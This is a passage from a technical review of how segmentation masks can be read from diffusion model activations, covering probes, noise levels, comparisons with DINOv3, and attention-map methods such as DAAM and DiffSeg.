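The method suits medicine well, because hospitals hold many unlabelled scans and experts' masks are expensive. Rosnati, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Robust semi-supervised segmentation with timestep ensembling diffusion models*, trained a diffusion model on about 108,000 unlabelled chest X-rays. They then segmented the lungs using between 1 and 197 labelled X-rays from another collection, JSRT. They tested on held-out JSRT images, the NIH set (a labelled subset of the X-rays that trained the diffusion model) and the Montgomery set, which was new to both the diffusion model and the classifier.

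Medical studies usually report the Dice score, which is twice the area two masks share divided by the sum of their areas. It is generally higher than IoU. For example, a mask with a Dice score of 80% has an IoU of 67%. The table gives Dice scores in per cent after training on a single labelled X-ray.

| Method | JSRT | NIH | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained only on the labelled X-ray | 84.4 | 68.5 | 77.1 |
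| Baranchuk and colleagues' recipe | 90.8 | 63.3 | 79.3 |
| Same recipe with eight noise levels from t = 1 to t = 800 | 93.7 | 70.3 | 80.7 |
| One classifier applied at each of the eight levels, predictions averaged | 93.1 | 80.3 | 90.5 |

The original method clearly helps on images like the labelled one. On the NIH images, it scored lower than a network trained from scratch, even though the diffusion model had learned from that same kind of X-ray. The earlier robustness test blurred photographs or added noise to them, so it did not cover a switch to another hospital's images.

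Rosnati and colleagues trace the weakness to two causes. First, t = 50 and above is too noisy, and activations at smaller values, such as 1, 10 and 25, transfer better. Even a logistic regression on the activations at t = 1 alone beat the original recipe on the NIH and Montgomery images with one, three or six labels. Second, stacking activations from several noise levels makes the classifier's input very long, so it has too many weights to learn from so few labels. Their version trains one classifier with the same weights for every noise level and averages its predictions.

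The shared classifier also gives some evidence about whether a diffusion unit's meaning stays the same across noise levels. With one labelled X-ray, it scored 91.1%, 91.6% and 91.7% on JSRT when applied only at t = 1, t = 10 or t = 25, respectively. The same weights on the same units find the lungs at all three levels, so the activations seem to encode "lung" in much the same way at low noise. However, lungs are large and easy to find, and the three noise levels are close together.

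Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-efficient Multi-organ Segmentation Method with Diffusion Model*, took on a harder task, segmenting 13 organs in abdominal CT scans. To avoid the memory needed to stack activations for every pixel, they turned the noise-predicting U-Net into a segmentation network by replacing its output layer with a classification head. Training only the head gave unsatisfactory masks, probably because it sits at the end of the decoder, while the most informative blocks are in the middle. They then trained the whole decoder as well and reached Dice scores of 71.56% with 1% of the labels and 78.51% with 10%. These scores show that training to remove noise is a useful start for a segmentation network. They are weaker evidence about what the original activations contain, because training the decoder changed those activations.

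### VPD and ODISE

Baranchuk and colleagues said their method's main limitation was that it needs a good diffusion model for the kind of images being segmented. In 2021, such a model was hard to get for datasets as varied as ImageNet. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion soon removed this obstacle because they can generate almost any subject. *Diffusion Models and Representation Learning* (Fuest, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how these latent diffusion models work. An autoencoder first compresses the image, the U-Net removes noise from the compressed version, and cross-attention layers bring in the text prompt.

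Diffusion activations depend on the prompt, but photographs usually come without one. ODISE, a 2023 method, replaces the prompt with a learned substitute. It does open-vocabulary panoptic segmentation, which means that it gives every pixel a class, separates individual objects, and is not limited to a fixed list of classes. An image encoder called CLIP, trained to match pictures with text, turns the photograph into a vector. ODISE multiplies this vector entry by entry with learned weights and adds the result to the embedding of an empty prompt. It also uses a second set of learned weights to add the CLIP vector to the signal that encodes the noise level for the U-Net.

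Other researchers borrowed this component to match points between images, such as the same ear on two different cats. In *CleanDIFT*, Stracke, Baumann and colleagues (2024) repeated two of those studies without the component, arguing that its training on panoptic segmentation gave it an unfair advantage. The share of correctly matched points fell only from 64.0% to 63.7% in one case and from 69.6% to 68.6% in the other, so most of the accuracy came from Stable Diffusion's own activations.

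VPD, another 2023 method, also feeds features from a text encoder into the U-Net, and it trains the U-Net itself on the segmentation masks. In *MMDiff*, Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) retrained VPD and several other methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of everyday photographs, and VPD reached an mIoU of 82.4%. As with the CT scans, the result reflects both what the diffusion model learned from removing noise and what it learned afterwards from the masks. A method that keeps the diffusion model frozen gives better evidence on the question here, although VPD may well be the more useful tool.

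### Removing the noise

Adding noise to a photograph destroys some of the information one wants to extract, but the activations for a clean photograph at t = 0 are not the most useful ones either. To find out why, Stracke and colleagues fed pure noise into Stable Diffusion 2.1 and checked how much of the activations for a noisy photograph they could reproduce by scaling the activations for the noise alone. At t = 261, a setting popularized by an earlier method, the noise explained a substantial part of the variance. The activations for the clean photograph at t = 0 did not account for the rest. Some of what the network computes at medium noise levels depends on the noise level itself and cannot be obtained without adding noise. Using a clean photograph with a larger t gave worse results than using a noisy photograph.

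This is compatible with Baranchuk and colleagues' finding that the draw of noise makes almost no difference. They compared one draw with another, and every photograph in that experiment was noisy, so the draws could be equally harmful. The observation that X-rays work best near t = 1 also suggests that adding noise is harmful.

CleanDIFT solves the problem with a short round of extra training that needs no masks. A copy of the diffusion model receives the clean photograph and no noise level, while the frozen original receives the same photograph with noise added at a randomly chosen level t. At 11 places in the decoder, a small network that receives t transforms the copy's activations, and training makes the result as similar as possible to the original's activations. Each photograph appears at three noise levels per training step. After 400 steps, or about 30 minutes on one graphics processor,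 the copy's activations combine information from all noise levels. Stracke and colleagues then discard the small networks.

CleanDIFT tested its noise-free activations on PASCAL VOC with linear probes. The ordinary activations were best at about t = 100, and the noise-free ones beat them even there. The best t for ordinary activations was 261 for matching points and 299 for estimating depth, so a single set of activations that suits all three tasks saves a lot of tuning. On matching points, the noise-free activations raised the share of correct matches from 66.5% to 68.3%, even though the ordinary method averages over eight draws of noise and CleanDIFT runs the network only once.

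In 2024, Stable Diffusion activations predicted depth less accurately than DINOv2, a leading self-supervised encoder. The typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.469 for ordinary Stable Diffusion activations, 0.444 for the noise-free ones and 0.344 for DINOv2. Removing the noise closed about a fifth of the gap.

### Diffusion activations against DINOv3

In mid-2024, Fuest and colleagues expected diffusion models to increasingly challenge the best methods for learning image features. The strongest competitor today is DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder from 2025 trained specifically to produce features that vary sensibly from one image patch to the next. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its largest version, with 7 billion parameters, reaches an mIoU of 86.6% on PASCAL VOC with the encoder frozen and only a linear classifier trained on the masks. It reaches 55.9% on ADE20K, a harder set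 of varied scenes.

Akarken and colleagues made the most direct attempt to catch up. They froze FLUX, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters and a transformer in place of the U-Net. They generated a caption for each photograph automatically and took activations from four layers at four noise levels. A small transformer learned how to weight each noise level at each position, and a decoder turned the result into masks. Together, the trainable parts have about 36 million parameters and are far from linear. The table shows some of their scores on PASCAL VOC, all from the same training schedule.

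| Features | Diffusion model or encoder | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Hyperfeatures (U-Net, several noise levels) | Frozen | 67.6% |
| MMDiff (FLUX) | Frozen | 78.9% |
| VPD (U-Net) | Fine-tuned | 82.4% |
| DINOv3 | Fine-tuned | 83.1% |
| MMDiff and DINOv3 together | Frozen | 85.0% |

Akarken and colleagues conclude that frozen diffusion features are competitive with encoders fine-tuned on the masks. That is generous, since FLUX alone scores 4.2 points below DINOv3 B/16, a much smaller model. The largest DINOv3 scores 86.6% with a linear classifier, which also suggests a clear lead for DINOv3, although the set-up was different. More interestingly, the last row shows that adding FLUX activations to DINOv3 gives a better score than either alone (85.0% in the table, 84.4% in the text), so FLUX has some information that DINOv3 lacks or makes harder to use.

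Their claim that combining noise levels raises the mIoU by 28.7 points also needs correcting. The mIoU is 50.2% with one noise level and 78.9% with four, but the four-level result also uses attention maps for chosen concepts as input. With those maps, a single noise level reaches 63.8%, so combining levels adds about 15 points. Even that may be too high, since the single level has practically no noise, and Stable Diffusion, at least, segments better with some noise.

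With very few labels, DINOv3's advantage is larger. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) segments a new image from one annotated example without training anything further. It clusters the patches of the new image, finds the cluster most similar to the annotated region in the example, and merges it with other clusters that resemble both. The researchers also ran this procedure on the activations of other frozen networks, adjusting its settings for each. On COCO-20i, a benchmark with 80 classes of everyday objects, the mIoU was 57.6% with DINOv3, 45.1% with DINOv2 and 33.2% with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

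Part of this gap may come from the procedure, which Cuttano and colleagues designed around DINOv3's strengths. It includes a correction for DINOv3's tendency to match patches that lie at the same position in both images. Without the correction, DINOv3 still reaches 54.5%, 21 points above Stable Diffusion. The procedure also favours networks in which simple similarity between activations reflects meaning, because it cannot ignore irrelevant activations as a trained classifier could. Stable Diffusion's score of 33.2% may therefore depend more on how prominent the concepts are in its activations than on whether they are there.

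Fine-tuning does not solve the problem for diffusion models either. DiffewS, a version of Stable Diffusion trained to segment from examples, scores 71.3% on COCO-20i, the dataset it was trained on. On a test of object parts, it scores 34.0%, while DINOv3 with Cuttano and colleagues' procedure scores 50.5%. On a test of finding one particular object again, DiffewS scores 35.2% and DINOv3 with the same procedure scores 67.0%.

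DINOv3 also does surprisingly well on chest X-rays. From one example, it segments the lungs with an mIoU of 78.8%, equivalent to a Dice score of about 88%. Rosnati and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 108,000 X-rays, and their best method had Dice scores of 80.3% and 90.5% on the two test sets that differed from the labelled X-ray. This comparison is rough because the test images and scoring differ, but it weakens the case for training a diffusion model on one's own scans just to reduce the number of labels needed.

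DINOv3's lead may not hold for every kind of image. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares it with ordinary ImageNet pretraining for finding defects on industrial surfaces. With frozen networks, the difference was small, and the ImageNet network was even slightly better on images of rubber rings. DINOv3 did noticeably better only when the whole network was trained on the defect masks. None of these studies repeated Baranchuk and colleagues' experiment with DINOv3 in place of MAE, so a diffusion model trained on one narrow kind of image may still be competitive on such images. For everyday photographs with only a few masks, DINOv3 is now the better starting point, and diffusion activations are mainly useful as a supplement.

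Diffusion activations have a more distinctive use when the diffusion model also generates the images. The model computes the activations as it generates each image, so a decoder trained on a few real masks can produce a mask along with it. Akarken and colleagues used FLUX and DINOv3 features together to label a generated training set, then trained a separate segmentation network on it. That network reached 78.9% on PASCAL VOC without any real training images, compared with 75.2% when the labels came from DINOv3 alone and 84.8% when the training images were real photographs. Training on the generated images first, then on the real ones, gave 87.8%.

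## Linear probes on diffusion activations

Baranchuk and colleagues used classifiers with hidden layers, so their masks don't show whether the classes are linearly decodable. Other researchers have tested this by training linear probes on diffusion activations.

Even a linear probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. A layer of Stable Diffusion may have 1,280 units at each position, enough for some weighted sum to fit a small set of training pixels by accident. Testing on held-out images reveals this overfitting. Keeping the probe small also helps, because a probe with more weights is better able to compute the concept itself. Researchers also need a baseline, usually the same probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy's activations still depend on the image, so any accuracy the probe achieves on them comes from the input and the probe's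 own training.

### Objects and backgrounds in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used all of these controls to test whether Stable Diffusion v1.4 separates a picture's salient object, the one that stands out most to a viewer, from its background. They generated 1,000 images from different prompts, each in 15 denoising steps, and used the pretrained model TRACER to mark the salient object in every finished image. They discarded offensive or distorted images, images without depth (such as black-and-white comics) and images in which TRACER found no object. This left 617 images, 246 for training and 371 for testing.

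Each probe reads the output of one self-attention layer, in which every image position gathers information from all the others, at one denoising step:

prediction = softmax(upsample(W · a))

Here a is the list of activations at one position, and W is a matrix with one row for "object" and one for "background". The softmax turns the two scores at each pixel into probabilities. The layers have 320, 640 or 1,280 units, so a probe has at most 2,560 weights, while each of Baranchuk and colleagues' ten classifiers has more than a million. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 16 layers at each of the 15 steps. With only two classes, picking the higher score is the same as comparing one weighted sum with a threshold, so the probe tests linear decodability in the strict sense.

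They scored the masks with Dice, as the X-ray studies did. The Dice score is twice the area two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. For a single pair of masks, a Dice score of D corresponds to an IoU of D / (2 − D), so 0.85 corresponds to about 0.74.

| Activations that the probe reads | Dice at step 5 | Dice at step 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers | 0.84 | 0.85 |
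| Self-attention layer of the image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion with random weights (best probe) | not reported | 0.30 |

The random network is an easy baseline. If the object covered a fifth of the image, a probe that marked every pixel as "object" would score 0.33. The autoencoder, which compresses images for the diffusion network and decodes its results, is a harder baseline. Its activations give 0.71 at the last step, when the compressed image is clean, so much of the final score of 0.85 doesn't depend on the diffusion network.

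The early steps provide the stronger evidence. At step 5, a person can make out almost nothing in the decoded image, and a probe on the autoencoder's activations gets a Dice score of only 0.15, but a probe on the diffusion network's activations already gets 0.84. The diffusion network computes its activations from that same noisy image and the prompt, so the autoencoder's low score doesn't mean that the information is missing from the input. The diffusion network turns that information into a form that a linear probe can use.

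A high score at step 5 seems to conflict with Baranchuk and colleagues' finding that activations at high noise levels were nearly useless. One likely reason is that they added noise to finished photographs, and strong noise can permanently hide a photograph's layout. During generation there is no photograph to recover, and the layout that forms early tends to persist in the finished picture. The early activations and the final mask therefore agree partly because both reflect that layout. The score shows that the layout is fixed and readable early, but not that the network could find the object in an equally noisy photograph.

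Chen and colleagues also trained probes for depth, the distance from the viewer to each point in the scene. The typical error at the last step was 0.47 for Stable Diffusion, 0.84 for the autoencoder and at best 0.95 for the random network. Kim and colleagues had earlier used multilayer networks to read depth from another diffusion model, but these results suggest that reading it from Stable Diffusion, at least, doesn't require them.

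Convolutional layers gave weaker results than self-attention layers on both tasks. Their results began to improve only where the network had shrunk the image to 8 × 8 positions, so that a 3 × 3 filter covers much of the picture. Chen and colleagues think that telling foreground from background requires information from the whole image. The strongest linear evidence for Stable Diffusion therefore comes from self-attention layers, which are mostly absent from the GANs that researchers have dissected. The units dissected in those GANs are convolutional channels, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

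### Moving an object by editing activations

A probe can detect information that the rest of the network does not use. Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion uses the information a probe finds by editing the activations and looking at the resulting image.

1. Take the mask of the salient object in a test image and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The images are 512 pixels wide.
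2. Generate the image again from the same prompt and the same starting noise, and pause at each decoder self-attention layer during the first five steps.
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and adjust the activations by gradient descent until the probe reads the shifted mask.
4. Put the edited activations back and let the generation continue.
5. Run TRACER on the new picture and compare its mask with the shifted one.

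The median Dice score over 1,851 edited pictures was 0.69, compared with 0.46 between the shifted mask and the object in the original, unedited picture. This baseline is high because a large object still overlaps its own shifted copy. A square object 300 pixels wide has a Dice score of 0.44 with a copy shifted 100 pixels right and 100 pixels down. A similar edit using the depth probes, during the first three steps, reduced the typical difference between the requested and generated depth from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few examples, adding a second object to the requested depth map made one appear in the picture.

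The edits show that later computation depends on the activations the probe reads, which the probe scores alone could not establish. The objects didn't always end up where the mask specified, since a Dice score of 0.69 corresponds to an IoU of only about 0.53. The baseline involves no edit, so it doesn't show what an equally large edit in another direction would do, although a random change seems unlikely to move an object to the requested place.

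The experiment provides no evidence about single units. At each position, the gradient points along the difference between the probe's two rows of weights, which has an entry for every unit in the layer. Chen and colleagues also used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient separately for each value it updates, so the first update moves practically every unit by the same amount, however small the unit's weight in the probe. Even if one unit alone distinguished object from background, the edit would still change hundreds of others. In *GAN Dissection*, by contrast, Bau and colleagues removed objects by zeroing 20 chosen units.

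### Choosing which activations to read

A low probe score may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong activations. In *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features*, Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier studies mostly used activations that pass between the large modules of the U-Net. Newer diffusion models have many more activations inside their transformer modules, such as the query vectors that an attention layer uses to compute its weights. They counted 279 candidate activations in SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.5.

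They narrowed these down to 63 by looking at visualizations. They dropped the encoder and most of the later decoder, where the noise remains visible. They also dropped most activations inside self-attention layers, because nearby positions have similar values there even when they show different things. For each remaining activation, they trained ten small multilayer classifiers, using the procedure and the horse and bedroom photographs from Baranchuk and colleagues' study. The table gives some of the mIoU results for SDXL's decoder.

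| Single activation | Horses | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Best inside a transformer module, lowest resolution | 58.95% | 45.26% |
| Best passing between modules, lowest resolution | 58.36% | 41.54% |
| Best at the middle resolution | 49.08% | 31.75% |

Probing inside the transformer modules makes little difference for horses but adds almost four points for bedrooms, which are more complex scenes. The best activation also depends on the kind of image. Even among activations at the lowest resolution, bedroom scores range from 29.34% to 45.26%, so probing one arbitrary layer could badly underestimate the model.

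The choice of activations had a much larger effect on ADE20K. With SDXL frozen and a large segmentation network trained on top, the conventional activations gave an mIoU of 27.78%, and four activations selected by Meng and colleagues gave 43.45%. For the older Stable Diffusion v1.5, the same change only raised the mIoU from 40.26% to 41.07%. If only the conventional activations were used, SDXL would appear to represent the classes far less well than v1.5.

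Their selection is less useful for linear probes. The ranking comes from classifiers with hidden layers, and linear probes might give a different ranking. They also excluded the activations that a layer adds to the main stream of the network, without measuring them, because they looked noisy. The self-attention outputs that Chen and colleagues probed appear to be of this kind, and they still gave a Dice score of 0.85, so looking noisy isn't a reliable sign that a linear probe will fail.

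### Many classes in diffusion transformers

Separating an object from its background is easier than naming the object. Several studies have trained linear probes to distinguish many classes, mostly on diffusion transformers. The usual datasets are PASCAL VOC 2012, with 20 object classes, and ADE20K, with 150 classes.

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning Residuals for Diffusion Models via Representation Feedback*, trained diffusion transformers on ImageNet without class labels. They froze each model, joined the activations of two or four layers and trained a single linear layer, after a normalization, to predict the class at each of 16 × 16 positions. Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, probed a Decoupled Diffusion Transformer (DDT), which has separate blocks for encoding the noisy image and predicting how to remove the noise. They probed only the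 encoder blocks and reported the best result over all blocks and noise levels. The table shows the mIoU.

| Model | Activations used | VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-B (Xiang and colleagues) | Two layers | 64.34% | 30.48% |
| DiT-L (Xiang and colleagues) | Four layers | 70.52% | 33.04% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 (reference in Xiang and colleagues) | Not a diffusion model | 66.40% | 31.80% |
| DDT-XL (Ji and colleagues) | Best single block | 53.8% | 27.9% |
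| DDT-XL (Ji and colleagues) | Several blocks | 56.9% | 29.8% |
| DDT-XL without residual connections (Ji and colleagues) | Several blocks | 63.1% | 30.0% |

A linear probe can therefore decode many object classes from these activations with useful accuracy, about as well as from DINO, a self-supervised encoder from 2021. The largest DINOv3 model scores far higher on both datasets with a linear classifier. The coarse grid probably explains part of this gap. These diffusion transformers process 256 × 256 pixel images on a 16 × 16 grid, so each position covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse for a probe to outline a thin chair leg.

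Diffusion training may not account for all of Xiang and colleagues' scores. Their models work on images compressed by VA-VAE, an autoencoder trained to align with a pretrained vision encoder. A linear classifier on the compressed image alone, without any diffusion model, correctly classifies 40.04% of ImageNet images, compared with 70.15% for the best layer of DiT-L. There is no such baseline for segmentation, so we can't tell how much of the 70.52% on VOC could be reached from the compressed image alone. Ji and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder and left out the alignment with a pretrained encoder that DDT training normally includes, so their lower scores are cleaner evidence of what learning to remove noise produces by itself.

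Ji and colleagues' results also show that models that generate similarly good images can differ in how well linear probes read classes from their activations. They trained two versions of a smaller DDT, one with 20 encoder and 4 decoder blocks and one with 12 of each. The two have similar Fréchet Inception Distances (a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) of 8.98 and 8.82, respectively. On VOC, the best block gives an mIoU of 50.5% in the version with 20 encoder blocks but only 39.0% in the other. The classes may become readable later in the network, in decoder blocks that the probes didn't cover. In the 20-block encoder, block 15 was the best for classifying whole images, and the shorter encoder doesn't reach that depth.

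Removing the residual connections, which carry each block's input past the block unchanged, raised mIoU on VOC by about six points, even though the redesigned encoder has fewer blocks. On ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, whose scenes are more complex, the gain from a single block was at most one point, and at the larger size the ADE20K score fell slightly. Combining several blocks helped the redesigned models more on these scenes. Ji and colleagues explain that residual connections mix information from different depths into every block, while the redesigned blocks hold more abstract information and less detail.

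### How the scale and coding of activations affect a probe

*DINOv3* and the diffusion studies use different models and resolutions, but probe scores can also vary widely on the same model. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports that in diffusion transformers, a few fixed channels have huge values at every position and carry little local information. These models already contain a step called AdaLN, which normalizes the activations and then scales and shifts each channel. Applying AdaLN to FLUX's activations before training a segmentation head raised the mIoU on ADE20K from 44.8% to 54.8%.

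Scaling and shifting the channels adds no information, and a linear head could in principle learn the same factors. Part of the ten-point gain may come from the normalization dividing the activations at each position by their own spread, which a linear head can't do. The rest probably comes from easier training, because gradient descent works poorly when a few inputs are far larger than the others. Two studies that probe the same layer can therefore disagree just because one rescaled the activations first.

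In diffusion transformers, scores on tasks such as matching points between images usually rise with depth and then fall. Researchers have commonly attributed the fall to a shift from coarse to fine information. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, compared matching the activations directly with matching them after a trained linear layer. The trained layer helped at every depth, but most in the late layers. They attribute this to the late layers writing the network's output into the same activations, which makes the information about the objects harder to read without removing it.

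They also zeroed the outputs of the feed-forward layers in the early blocks. The model's loss on its training task rose from 0.385 to 0.418, but direct matching improved. The early feed-forward layers evidently store information that the model needs for its output but that interferes with direct comparison. This fits the low score of Stable Diffusion in Cuttano and colleagues' segmentation procedure, which also compares activations directly. However, the experiments concern matching rather than segmentation and used transformers much smaller than FLUX.

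### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations

Xu and Zheng trained linear and nonlinear extractors on the same GAN activations, so they could measure how much the linear restriction reduces performance. None of the diffusion studies discussed here does this for many classes. Rosnati and colleagues came closest with a logistic regression on chest X-rays, but it read activations at a different noise level from the multilayer classifiers, so the comparison mainly reflects the choice of noise level. We cannot compare the linear scores above with those of Akarken and colleagues' nonlinear decoder either, because the diffusion models differ too.

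The controls are also weaker with many classes. Chen and colleagues' probes had at most 2,560 weights, but a linear head on four layers of 1,024 units that predicts 150 classes has about 614,000. That is modest for ADE20K, with its more than 20,000 annotated images, but would be a lot for 20 photographs. Xiang and colleagues used the same layers for every model they compared at a given size, whereas Ji and colleagues searched for the best block and noise level, which tends to inflate the scores. Both studies would benefit from a randomly initialized network as a control, since a linear head of this size might learn something about large, uniform regions such as sky from colour alone.

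Most of the evidence from linear probes, including Stracke and colleagues' probes on Stable Diffusion 2.1, concerns whole objects. It would be most informative to compare linear and nonlinear probes of diffusion activations on the small facial parts in Baranchuk and colleagues' photographs, because the linear extractor for GAN faces fell furthest behind on small classes.

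## Segmentations read from attention maps

A probe needs masks to learn from, but researchers have also made masks without training a classifier, using the weights over image positions that attention layers compute every time a diffusion model runs. This removes the worry that the probe learned the concept itself instead of finding it in the model's features. However, the scores depend heavily on new choices, such as which words to put in the prompt and how to combine the maps from dozens of layers.

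### One attention layer

An attention layer computes a matrix of weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Each row of Q is a query, a vector of d numbers that the layer computes from the activations at one image position. Each row of K is a key, a vector of the same length for something the position can take information from. The dot product of a query and a key is large when they match. The softmax turns each row of dot products into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the activations at that position.

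Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16 self-attention layers and 16 cross-attention layers, on grids from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 positions. Each layer has eight heads, which compute attention in parallel with different learned weights. The keys come from the image in self-attention and from the prompt in cross-attention, where the model converts the prompt to 77 tokens (words, pieces of words, padding, and markers for the start and end). The table gives the shapes for one head on a 16 × 16 grid.

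| | Cross-attention | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of A | 256 × 77 | 256 × 256 |
| One map | A column: the weight each position gives to one word | A row: the weight one position gives to every position |
| What sums to 1 | The weights of all tokens at one position | The weights of one map over the image |

Before the softmax, a word's score at a position is a weighted sum of the activations there, apart from a normalization step. The score is therefore a linear readout, like the probes in the previous section, but its weights come from the model and its text encoder instead of from training on masks. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so comparing two words at a position in one head is also a linear test. A good mask from a single cross-attention head would be evidence that a concept is linearly decodable.

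A segmentation read from attention maps would not be evidence that the concept is unit-aligned. If we mixed the units as in the Hadamard example and had the layer undo the mixing, every attention map would stay the same.

### From a word to a mask

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, wanted to know which parts of a generated image each word of the prompt influences. Their method, DAAM, takes all of a word's cross-attention maps from one run of Stable Diffusion 2.0, enlarges them to the size of the image, and adds them up over heads, layers and denoising steps. If D_k[x, y] is the total for word k at a pixel, the pixel belongs to the word's mask when

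D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max D_k

where the maximum runs over the whole image and τ is a number between 0 and 1. The threshold is relative to the map's own peak, so every word gets a mask, even a word for something that isn't in the picture.

To test the masks, Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from COCO captions and drew masks by hand for the countable nouns that appeared in them. At τ = 0.4, DAAM reached an mIoU of 60.7%. Marking the whole image scored 21.1%, and CLIPSeg, which also receives the nouns but was trained on masks, scored 71.6%. On 100 images from captions with randomly swapped nouns, DAAM still reached 58.3%.

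In this test, DAAM did not have to choose between words, because it received only nouns that were in the image and segmented each one separately. Assigning each pixel of a photograph to one class from a list is harder. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) ran DAAM on this task with PASCAL VOC and the newer model SDXL, and DAAM's mIoU was only 5.9%. Its mean average precision, which measures how well each word's map ranks the pixels before any choice between words, was 75.7%. So the maps locate the objects, but their values are not comparable between words.

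A word's map also measures its influence, which can extend well beyond the object the word names. Tang and colleagues found that the maps of descriptive adjectives spread far outside the object they describe, and that changing only the adjective changes the whole picture, even when the layout is held fixed. Prompts that name two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, often produce only one of them, and the two words' maps overlap more in such cases.

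### Grouping pixels without words

Self-attention doesn't need a prompt. Tian, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Diffuse, Attend, and Segment*, observed that a position gives most of its weight to positions in the same object, and that two positions in the same object have similar maps. Their method, DiffSeg, runs Stable Diffusion once on a clean photograph with an empty prompt. It tells the network that t = 300 but adds no noise. The rest is post-processing:

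1. Average the eight heads of each self-attention layer, enlarge the maps to 64 × 64, and average over the layers, giving finer grids more weight. The result is 4,096 maps, one per position, each summing to 1.
2. Take the maps at an evenly spaced grid of positions as starting points.
3. Measure the difference between two maps p and q as ½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. Average each starting map with all the maps that differ from it by less than a threshold.
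4. Merge the averaged maps with each other by the same rule, several times over.
5. Enlarge the remaining maps to the size of the image and assign each pixel to the map with the highest value there.

DiffSeg doesn't require the user to set the number of segments, although its threshold strongly affects that number. On COCO-Stuff-27, a benchmark with 27 broad classes, DiffSeg outperformed the best earlier method of its kind by 17 points of mIoU and 26 points of pixel accuracy.

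DiffSeg doesn't name its segments, so an evaluator has to match them to the annotated classes before computing mIoU. In *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies*, Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan (2026) chose the best one-to-one assignment, and DiffSeg reached 43.7% on COCO-Stuff-27. That score measures how good the outlines are when the annotations supply the names.

*EmerDiff* (2024) segments images by intervening on the network. It divides a low-resolution feature map into regions, changes the activations in one region at a time and records which output pixels change. Pixels that respond to the same region form a segment, so the outlines can be much finer than the feature map's grid. Like Chen and colleagues' edits of self-attention outputs, these interventions show that later computation uses the grouping, but they don't assign classes to the segments.

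### Wheels at low noise, trucks at high noise

Nakhli and colleagues found that the noise level largely determines whether a diffusion model's activations group a pixel with part of an object, the whole object or the surrounding scene. They multiplied the self-attention matrix by activations from the last layer of the U-Net's encoder, which gave each position a weighted average of the activations at the positions it attends to. They then computed how similar these averages were for every pair of positions. At low noise, the positions most similar to one on a truck's tyre were on the wheels. At higher noise they covered the whole truck, and at still higher noise they included the surrounding building.

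In every diffusion model tested on PASCAL VOC, which has annotations for both objects and their parts, the maps overlapped better with part masks at low t and with object masks at high t. Baranchuk and colleagues had similarly found that trained classifiers could recognize large classes at higher noise levels than small ones. A label such as "wheel" for a position's map therefore applies only to a range of noise levels, and the range differs from pixel to pixel.

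Nakhli and colleagues use this to choose a noise level for each pixel. They compare a pixel's similarity map across all noise levels, find where it changes abruptly, and treat each stretch between changes as a level of abstraction. Most pixels have three to five stretches, and the second, counting from low noise, gave the best masks. The table shows the mIoU after matching segments to classes. Both earlier diffusion methods used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 512 × 512 images. DiffCut groups the encoder's activations without using attention maps.

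| Method | COCO-Stuff-27 | Cityscapes | ADE20K | VOC | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSeg | 43.7% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| DiffCut | 19.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% | 36.0% | 40.8% |
| Nakhli and colleagues | 45.0% | 27.8% | 45.3% | 58.2% | 55.4% |
| DINOv3 with a graph-cutting algorithm | 40.2% | 9.0% | 16.4% | 38.3% | 37.2% |

Choosing the noise level accounts for only part of the gain. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, it added 2.2 points to the 25.6% mIoU that the same similarity maps reached at one fixed noise level. When Nakhli and colleagues still chose the noise level but replaced the similarity maps with plain self-attention maps, the mIoU dropped to 17.7%, below DiffSeg's score.

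The last row is surprising because DINOv3 far outperformed Stable Diffusion when Cuttano and colleagues segmented images from one labelled example. The result here may be partly due to running DINOv3's activations through a general clustering algorithm instead of a procedure built for them. Still, the ranking of the two networks evidently depends on whether the task is to find outlines or to recognize the same class in a new image.

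### Spreading a word's map over an object

Cross-attention maps give the class but only rough outlines, and self-attention maps give outlines without a class, so it makes sense to combine them. *SeeDiff* (Park, Jo and Baik, 2025) starts from a word's cross-attention map on the 16 × 16 grid, which highlights only a few parts of the object. It takes the positions where this map exceeds a threshold as seeds, averages their self-attention maps to get a larger region, and repeats the process on finer grids.

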